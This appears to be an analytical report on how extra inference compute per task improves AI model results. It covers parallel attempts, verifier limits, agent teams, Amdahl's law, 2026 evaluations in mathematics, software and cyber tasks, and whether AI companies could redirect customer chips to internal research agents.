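Parallel attempts avoid the limit on speed. Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time it tries, and its attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. When the chance of success per attempt, p, is small, it takes about 0.7/p attempts to have a 50% chance of at least one success and about 2.3/p to have a 90% chance.

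With enough chips, the owner can make all these attempts at once. An attempt of a million tokens takes 2.8 hours at 100 tokens a second, and the fleet could run 35,000 attempts in parallel. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the fleet would have a 97% chance of finding at least one solution in that time. A user running one attempt at a time would wait more than three years on average. If the formula held in practice, controlling a large fleet would be a great advantage on problems like this.

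Brown and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. On programming contest problems, coverage for Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

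These are large gains, but much smaller than the formula predicts from the average success rates. If every SWE-bench Lite problem had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 14 attempts would solve 91% of them and 250 would solve almost all.

The averages don't show how much p varies from problem to problem. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a set, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average p is 5%, for which the formula gives 90% coverage after 45 attempts. The true coverage is just under 50%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

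*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found this pattern in Brown and colleagues' data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded in 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, the model would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The measured success rates gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

The same reasoning applies to a single unsolved problem. If there is an even chance that the model lacks an idea the solution needs, running more attempts cannot raise the chance of success above 50%, because every attempt would lack the same idea. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once a model has solved the easy problems in a set, each further solution often takes exponentially more parallel compute.

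Adding a different model helps only if it fails on different problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on the mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.80. If their failures had been independent, mixing the two would have added about 5 percentage points to the success rate, but Iyengar found a gain of only 1.6 points. He also looked at 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, which all failed on the same 26 of the 500 software problems.

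Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* that the best way to use inference compute depends on the problem's difficulty. Revising an answer in sequence tended to work better when the first attempt was roughly right, while harder problems, which might need a different approach, tended to benefit more from parallel attempts or a search. Matching the method to the problem achieved the same results as choosing the best of many independent attempts, with about a quarter of the compute. On problems where a small model already had some success, extra inference compute could help it beat a model 14 times larger. On the hardest questions, extra inference compute helped very little, and more pre-training worked better.

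### Recognising the right answer

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, even if nobody can tell which. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts per mathematics problem from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried picking a final answer by majority vote, with a model trained to score answers, or with both. The largest accuracy gain from the same increase in attempts was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote fails when the right answer appears only a few times in 10,000 attempts, because a more common wrong answer wins.

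A verifier that accepts or rejects each attempt can find rare answers, but its mistakes also set a limit. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer it accepts. A given attempt is right and accepted with probability p, or wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

p ÷ (p + f(1 − p)).

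The number of attempts does not appear in this expression. The table shows the results for a verifier that accepts 2% of wrong answers.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance of a right answer | Attempts for a 90% chance | Chance that the first accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 11 | 93% |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 72% |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 5% |

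More attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right. In the 5% row, 45 attempts have a 90% chance of including a right answer, but the system submits a right answer only about 70% of the time. In the last row, about 19 out of 20 accepted answers are wrong. For 90% of them to be right, the verifier could accept only about one in every 9,000 wrong answers.

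Some fields have a verifier this good. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs of the formal statement it receives, so *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) treats it as an exception to the limit. Unit tests, the short checks programmers write for their code, are less reliable because they cover only some of the ways a program can fail.

Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm done by wrong answers, such as programs with hidden bugs. On a set of short programming tasks, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if compute was free. The first few attempts solve most of the easy problems, and on the harder ones that remain, an answer that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. When a bug does more harm than a correct program does good, it can be best not to use a weak model at all.

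They concluded that a weak model with unlimited attempts often cannot match one attempt by a much stronger model, because too many of its accepted programs are wrong. Iyengar found that the tests also accepted a larger share of strong models' wrong programs. They accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. The two findings are compatible because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. For example, if GPT-4o got 90% of programs right and Vicuna-7B got 10% right, about 97% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be right, compared with 88% of Vicuna-7B's. But a company can't assume that a verifier's error rate on one model will be the same for the next.

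Checking an answer more than once should help if the checks make independent mistakes. Two such checks that each accept 2% of wrong answers would together accept 0.04%. In the last row of the table, that would raise the reliability of accepted answers from 5% to 71%.

In practice, different checks often make the same mistakes too, so more verification can raise the limit on success in one subject and barely change it in another. Iyengar studied eight language models that judged answers to mathematics problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of relying on one changed the final success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA's science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same change added 4.8 points with 64 attempts per question.

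### Teams of agents

Some problems have better and worse solutions instead of right and wrong ones. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N independent attempts will on average score

μ + a × σ,

where a is about 1.5 for ten attempts, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. Each tenfold increase in compute adds less than the last, even with a perfect scorer.

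Agents can raise their mean score by sharing what they learn. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared three ways to use up to 100 agents on tasks that included making chip code faster, formalising mathematics and attacking a browser. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could check its score at any time. Some worked alone, some formed one large team and some formed teams of ten. Team members shared notes in a forum and had no manager.

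Ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On one formal mathematics task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0. Four tasks also tested a single team of 100, and the ten small teams scored 8 to 30% higher than it on all four. On those tasks, a single team did worse with 100 members than with 64.

The formula for the best of N attempts helps explain why. On the machine learning task described earlier, lone agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 agents should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. A single team of 100 produces only one result, so there are no others to choose from. Earlier research also suggests that large groups tend to settle on one approach and stop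 exploring others.

All these tasks had an automatic scorer. The 100 agents are only about 0.3% of the 35,000 chains the fleet could run. Agents working alone were already close to their limit at 100, since 50 of them achieved 81 to 100% of the gain that 100 did. Teams were still improving at 100 agents, but the experiment does not show how much more they would improve with additional agents.

On other work, a team of agents can do worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping total compute equal. The results depended on how easily the work divided. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39 to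 70%. Each agent in a team had only a share of the token budget and had to use some of it on messages, which left out part of what the agent knew.

Teams also helped less when a single agent already performed well. In Kim and colleagues' results, adding agents tended to lower performance once one agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is approximate because their statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in performance.

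The two studies found different effects from putting one agent in charge. Kim and colleagues found that independent agents amplified mistakes 17.2-fold, while a coordinator that checked the agents' work kept this to 4.4-fold. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' experiments, teams did worse when one agent assigned the work. This may be because their agents could already check their work with the automatic scorer, which left fewer mistakes for a coordinator to catch.

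### Work that can't be divided

Even a well-organised team has to wait for steps that depend on earlier ones. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, gives the resulting limit on speed. If a share s of the work must happen in sequence and n workers divide the rest equally, the work goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n).

This factor cannot exceed 1/s, however many workers there are. If 10% of a project must happen in sequence, no number of agents can finish it more than ten times faster than one agent would.

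The table applies the law to a billion-token project that would take one chain 116 days at 100 tokens a second.

| Share that must happen in sequence | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58 days | 58 days | 58 days |
| 10% | 12.6 days | 11.6 days | 11.6 days |
| 1% | 2.3 days | 1.2 days | 1.2 days |
| 0.1% | 1.3 days | 3.1 hours | 2.8 hours |

A fleet of 10,000 agents is much faster than a fleet of 100 only in the last two rows of the table. With 10% of the work in sequence, the extra 9,900 save one day. The owner would do better to use them on other projects, or to speed up the sequential part. Running every chain ten times as fast would cut every time in the table to a tenth, so someone in a hurry might pay a high price for fast serving even when ordinary chips are plentiful.

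The sequential share can change with the method. *Parason* (2026) describes systems that train models to split their reasoning into parallel branches and merge the results, which shortens the longest chain. The law also leaves out coordination overhead, so the times in the table are the best possible. Kim and colleagues' planning results show that this overhead can exceed the benefit of dividing the work.

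Some of the sequential time is spent waiting for results rather than generating tokens. An agent may have to wait an hour for a test suite, a week for a training run or months for a laboratory result before it knows what to try next. Faster reasoning does not shorten these waits. More agents can run several experiments at once, but only if no experiment's design depends on another's result.

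## What has extra compute per task been shown to buy?

The size of the unused inference budget depends on how much better current models do with more compute per task. Ordinary tests measure this poorly because they stop a model at a fixed number of tokens, steps or dollars, so a failure may only mean that the budget ran out. In 2026, several groups gave newer models much larger budgets on hard tasks and recorded how much the scores rose.

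### Raising the limit on five tests

In July 2026, AISI brought together its own results on extra compute per task in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's main experiment, six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five tests. Each model made ten attempts at every task, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, counting tokens read as well as written. When an attempt grew too long for the model's context, a summary replaced the earlier text. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but it learned whether each answer was right in only five of the ten attempts.

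One set of long attempts is enough to calculate the score at every smaller budget. If a model first gave a right answer after 4 million tokens, the attempt counts as a failure at smaller budgets and a success at larger ones.

The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above its usual level, or above the top of its usual range. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is that gain divided by the number of times the budget doubled.

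| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (work through a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
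| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench scores rose little in total because the benchmark's usual budget was already close to the limit. Each doubling of the budget raised them almost as much as it raised FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores had nearly stopped rising. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%, so most of the benefit on those tests falls within the range that evaluators already use.

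The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the experiment used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gain varied widely between models. With 12 problems, a gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half extra problems solved per model.

Longer attempts barely improved results on HealthBench, but making more attempts helped. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten attempts, the share of questions with at least one passing answer rose from 50% to 78%. The models could give better medical advice than they usually did, but someone would still have to recognise the better answer.

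The same problem affects the other scores. A task counted as solved if any submitted answer was right, even when the model had no way to identify which one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered most of the scores, so users without a reliable verifier can expect lower scores than those in the table.

Many attempts also ended long before the money ran out. A separate model stopped an attempt if at least three answers in a row were essentially the same. Even when the models received feedback that their answers were wrong, this rule ended about six in seven of the failed attempts on FrontierMath and nearly all of those on SWE-Bench Pro. A larger budget would not have helped these attempts unless something also led the model to try a new approach. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 39% of the failed attempts had used up their tokens.

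### Cyber tasks that take a person a day

AISI measured its largest gains on its own computer security tests. It gave ten models up to 50 million tokens for each of 71 short tasks. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million.

AISI converted these scores into time horizons at an 80% success rate. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, the sevenfold gain equals about 13 months of progress in the models.

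The cost was low. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. By comparison, 14 hours of a person's work would cost $1,680 at Ord's rate of $120 an hour.

The 20-fold increase in tokens lengthened the horizon only sevenfold, so each hour of human work took nearly three times as many tokens at the larger budget. AISI found slower growth when it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each of 289 security and software tasks. Tokens rose as roughly the 0.7 to 1.0 power of the time a person needs, so a task twice as long took 1.6 to 2 times as many. AISI's result reflects the tokens a task takes when everything goes well, while a horizon at 80% success also reflects the extra tokens needed to complete it reliably.

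AISI illustrates the relationship with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These round numbers rise much faster than the fitted curve. Going from one hour to a 40-hour week multiplies the tokens by about 1,000 in the illustration, but would multiply them by only 40 even with a power of 1.0. The fitted curve is the better guide within the range AISI tested, but neither can safely be used to predict how many tokens much longer tasks would need.

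Extra compute helped less on simulated cyberattacks that require many steps in sequence. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Over those 18 months, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose almost sixfold, from 1.7 to 9.8 out of 32. If that improvement came at a steady percentage rate, a 59% gain would have taken about five months, so using ten times the compute was equivalent to at most about five months of model progress.

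Finishing the exercise also required both a better model and a larger token budget. The best run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps. Anthropic's Mythos Preview later completed all 32, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, but no model has done so with fewer than 30 million tokens.

### Weeks of programming

Software tests show little benefit from larger budgets partly because their tasks are short. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which METR helped develop, tests whether models can rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, passing all but one of 2,001 checks. Epoch AI thinks a person without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Many other software tests stop at $1 to $10 per task, which is at most about 4% of what this run cost.

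A single run of one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Epoch AI originally allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs, and now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. Most of those 10 billion tokens would have to be text the agent reads, because at 100 tokens a second it could write only about 60 million in a week.

Even with these budgets, every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The leading model in June, Opus 4.7, solved 56% of tasks, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

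MirrorCode is also unusually favourable to long runs. The agent can run the original program to see the correct output, and can test its own version against examples at any time. Few software projects start with such an exact specification. The models may also have seen some of the original code in training, although they rebuilt several programs for which there was no sign of this. A single run at a single price shows that the model could use the money, but not how much of the result depended on the last few hundred dollars.

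### Open problems in mathematics

Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed hundreds of problems that remain open. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on 68 of them. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, chose ones that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Each model had to prove or disprove the statements in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. It had one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours.

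GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution, including failed attempts.

A pricing error nearly doubled Astra's budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the system charged it at an earlier model's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. As a result, Astra's failed attempts used $545 to $572 each. With the extra money it solved a third problem, at $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the score. The extra spending across the whole set was about $17,000, so the third solution cost more than the first two had on average. Astra also worked from the wrong remaining budget, and might have spent differently with the right figure.

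Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent settings. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a total of five problems solved for over $220,000.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
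| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt and three on only some attempts. For those three, a second or third attempt was worth paying for. In the last row, all 172 attempts on 56 problems failed. If those problems all had the same chance of success per attempt, that result would make a chance above about 1.7% unlikely. Even at 1.7%, it would take about 40 attempts to have a 50% chance of solving a particular problem, which would cost more than $20,000 at $550 per attempt.

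By 29 October, though, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). At least five of the 12 newly solved problems must have been among the 56 that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve. A better model, a larger budget or a better way of running the agent could explain this. Epoch AI noted in September that AI companies had disclosed little about the compute behind their mathematical results, so outsiders cannot tell which of these explains it.

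The two successful runs in the original test each cost about $15 an hour. At that rate, an owner who wanted to spend $1 million on one problem would need more than seven years with a single agent, or about 2,800 agents to spend it in a day. The agent could delegate work to subagents, so $15 an hour may already pay for several chains of reasoning. Going from $300 to $1 million in a day therefore means making thousands of attempts, which helps only if each has some chance of success.

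### Where more tokens add little

Longer runs help less on tasks that lack a good automatic check. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on a mix of agent tasks and found that performance plateaued as runs got longer. Parallel attempts produced more correct answers, but the models often failed to select them.

*InfoOrgBench* (2026) found the same obstacle when agents organised scattered information. Combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra tripled the cost and changed the average score by half a point at most. Using an answer key to choose the best of the three added 4.5 points. A higher reasoning setting did not help either, but it used only 12% more tokens, too small an increase to support much of a conclusion about inference scaling.

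Agents that train other AI models still reach a limit, even though they can measure their progress. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), about 90% of the improvement on a set of school mathematics problems came in the first half of the agent's token budget. The remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents used extra tokens to refine their initial strategy and rarely found a better one.

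When a long run begins to level off, starting new attempts may be a better use of compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared longer runs with more attempts on a chess-style rating scale, using budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Making ten times as many independent attempts always adds 400 points on this scale, because the best result of the larger set beats the best of the smaller one ten times out of eleven. All four agent systems kept improving with longer runs, but beyond a certain budget they gained less than 400 points for each tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern on FrontierMath, where ten short attempts did better than one long one only when the total budget was above about 9 million tokens.

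The way a model is run can matter as much as the amount of compute it uses. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize's September 2026 post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes the model its task and earlier text, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the higher score, but ARC Prize treats the lower one as the fair comparison with other companies' models.

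The 37-point difference shows that a finished model can gain a great deal without further training, but it does not measure the effect of compute, because the harness changed. A fixed harness may also make a curve flatten early, for instance if the agent loses track of what it has already tried. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness throughout, so they regard their results as a lower bound.

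### How large is the unused budget, and is it growing?

In computer security, models could make use of at least 20 times the smaller budget that AISI tested, and possibly much more. A run costs $10 to $60, so spending could rise roughly 30- to 170-fold before it matched the $1,680 in wages for a 14-hour task, but nobody has shown that scores would keep rising that far. In mathematics, at least a tenfold increase is useful on FrontierMath, and spending several hundred dollars or more has helped on a few open problems. Large programming projects with exact tests can benefit from budgets hundreds of times the few dollars that other evaluations allow. Ordinary software problems benefit little from increases beyond the budgets already in use, and longer runs have shown almost no benefit for medical advice.

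These multiples are relative to what evaluators spend, and customers may spend more. A programmer who lets an agent work overnight already uses some of the compute that a test with a $10 limit would exclude. The figures are therefore better evidence of how much tests understate the models' abilities than of how much more the average customer could gain.

The gain from extra compute has grown with newer models, at least in computer security. AISI and Irregular found that models released before November 2025 gained less from very large token budgets, while newer ones could use 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons at the smaller budget double every 4.7 months, those at the larger budget double about every three months, and their ratio doubles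 roughly every eight. These are only rough estimates, because the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period than the comparison.

On most of the tests, newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. They used fewer tokens on some tests but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The two oldest models levelled off earlier on FrontierMath, while later ones generally kept improving. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

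Ruiloba Portilla found a similar lengthening in public benchmark data. Over time, scores generally peaked at higher token counts, and the only significant exception was a test of reading long documents. The gain from each extra token showed no consistent trend, but McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models also gained faster once they had begun to succeed. Their evidence is stronger on this point because they ran every model under the same conditions, whereas Ruiloba Portilla compared averages of different groups of models.

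On all five of AISI's main tests, newer models tended to gain less from splitting a fixed budget across ten attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. The trend is weak because it rests on only six models, but it suggests that the unused budget is growing mainly through longer runs, which spare chips alone cannot speed up.

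## Could a company turn its customers' chips to its own research?

A research programme can keep more agents busy than a single problem can, because it contains many separate questions. The leading AI companies already have the chips to run those agents, but customers are using a large share of that capacity. A company in a hurry could take some of it back to run its own research agents.

### Fleet sizes and what the chips do

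AI chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. The table gives December 2025 figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for the chips each company uses, whoever owns them.

| Company | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval |
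|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The fleets are larger now. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and the company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the same quarter. That is more computing power than OpenAI's whole fleet had at the end of 2025.

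In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and research, which includes training. Customers received a smaller share in 2024, when OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference, $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research compute, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. Only about a tenth of that year's combined research and training compute went into the final training runs of models OpenAI released, and the rest went into experiments and other training.

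Anthropic's split in 2025 was similar, with $4.1 billion for research and training and about $2.7 billion for serving customers, according to figures Epoch AI took from The Information. The best information on Google covers the whole company. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which runs Gemini for business customers and rents chips to other firms. The other half supports DeepMind and products such as recommender systems.

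A simple calculation also supports dividing compute evenly between training and inference. Suppose ten times more training lets a model do the same work with a tenth of the inference. Then 100 units of training and 1 of inference achieve the same as 10 units of each, but use 101 units in total instead of 20. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* concludes from this reasoning that using the same amount for both generally minimizes total compute. The calculation leaves out experiments, but it suggests that a successful company will usually have a large serving fleet.

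### What makes redirection easy

The chips that serve customers already have the model's weights in memory. To use them for research, the company only has to send them requests from its own agents instead of its customers. Each running copy of a model needs a few dozen chips, so the agents can work from many data centres at once. A rival that had copied the weights but had few chips could not do the same.

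The hardware is mostly suitable too. The five companies mainly use Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, all of which can both train and run models. Chips designed only for inference could still run agents, but not the training experiments those agents might need.

Even a small share of this capacity is large compared with a research staff. The earlier estimate of 7 million digital workers assumed that OpenAI was using about 480,000 H100-equivalents to run its models. One per cent of that capacity would provide 70,000 digital workers on the central estimate, or 4,000 at the low end of the range. Epoch AI put the combined staff of the frontier companies at roughly 10,000, not all of them researchers.

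### What makes it hard

A company that redirects chips from customers to research loses the revenue those chips were earning but still has to pay for them. Epoch AI estimates that from August to December 2025, OpenAI earned about $6 billion from services that used about $4 billion of inference compute. Each dollar of compute taken from customers would have cost it an average of $1.50 in lost sales. Anthropic, with revenue of $4.5 billion, would have lost about $1.67 per dollar on the 2025 figures above. A company that can rent more chips at the usual price is better off renting them and redirecting its own only when it can't get enough in time.

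In late 2025, OpenAI would have lost about $1.2 billion in sales if it had turned away all its customers for a month. That loss would since have grown steeply. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $105 billion a year, or almost $9 billion a month, according to Epoch AI (2026). Customers who lost access might also move to a competitor and stay there. A company could limit the damage by starting with free users, who bring in little immediate revenue.

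Lenders would object as well. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres. Investors lent much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged. They were lending against future sales, so a company that gave up those sales would find it harder to borrow for its next data centre.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, but a tenant can usually choose what work its rented chips do, including research. However, Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to OpenAI's models on chips they control. Epoch AI roughly estimates that including the chips Microsoft uses this way would add around 25% to OpenAI's compute, but OpenAI could not simply take those chips for research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also excludes the chips that Google rents to others, including Anthropic, from DeepMind's total.

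Experiments are harder to move onto customers' chips than agents are. A large training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so the company must find that many in one place, linked by fast connections. Small experiments can use almost any spare chips. Agents that need only small tests could therefore start at once, while those testing ideas at full scale might have to wait for a suitable cluster.

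A growing company could also take the less painful option of serving existing customers at the same level and giving all its new chips to research. If customers use half the fleet and the fleet quadruples every year, the company will gain as many chips as those customers use in three and a half months. Taking the customers' chips would therefore bring the extra research forward by only a few months. Giving all the new chips to research would still mean giving up growth in sales, at a time when demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, as Epoch AI reported in June.

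### Reported shifts of capacity

In the clearest transfer of 2026, SpaceXAI, then usually called xAI, agreed in May to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone was equal to about half of xAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The price was up to $15 billion a year, almost as much as OpenAI spent on all its compute in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by Cape Fear Advisors, reports from SpaceX's prospectus that the contract runs to May 2029 but that either side can cancel it. The deal shows that a very large block of chips can change users by agreement, but xAI was giving up capacity for revenue, not taking capacity from customers for its own research.

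Meta may be the closest case. In mid-2025, by outside estimates, about half of its AI compute went to frontier AI and half to the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Mark Zuckerberg then promised his new AI laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that the balance has shifted significantly towards frontier AI. Meta has published no figures to confirm this. It was also renting more chips, so the laboratory could have gained compute without taking any from the advertising business.

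OpenAI reportedly shifted its compute towards customers between 2024 and 2025. Its projected spending on research compute still rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion, according to Epoch AI, but the fleet serving customers grew faster. None of these examples is a reported case of a leading laboratory taking chips from paying customers to run its own agents.

### How many agents already work inside the companies

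Companies have been moving research compute to agents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2026 launch post for GPT-5.6, in which OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so coding inference must have started at 1% of research compute or less. Its current share is unknown because no company publishes the figure.

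OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A chart from an OpenAI report, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August.

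At the $120 an hour used earlier for a programmer, $600 pays for five hours of a person's work. If agents cost 5 to 28% as much as people, as in the research tasks measured in June and July, the same $600 buys as much work as about 2 to 12 people do in a day. Willison's best guess is that spending jumped in late July because employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the jump was a small deployment overhang inside one company, because researchers got a better model and quickly found chips to run much more of it.

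Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were working at a time on its most-used internal platform. It also said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. No outsider has checked any of the companies' figures in this part. The number of agents is also a poor measure of how much they achieve, since an agent may be waiting for a test to finish or repeating another's work.

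These reports fit a forecast in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the effective workforce of each frontier company would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

### An illustrative redirection

As an invented example, suppose a company's internal agents use 10% of its chips, customers use 50%, and experiments and training use the other 40%. If the company gives all the customers' chips to its agents, the agents' share rises to 60%, so it can run six times as many agents.

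Six times as many researchers will produce less than six times as much research, because they duplicate each other's work and sometimes have to wait for each other's results. If output grows as the square root of their number, it rises by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, so a month of full redirection would produce about 2.4 months' worth of research.

A company could expand its internal agents more abruptly if they now use a small share of its fleet. If 2,000 researchers each spent $600 a day on agents, the total would be about $440 million a year, less than 1% of OpenAI's planned $50 billion. The median may be well below the average, so the true share could be higher. But if internal agents used 1% of the fleet, redirection would give the company 51 times as many agents, and research output would rise about sevenfold on the same square-root rule.

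### The experiment bottleneck

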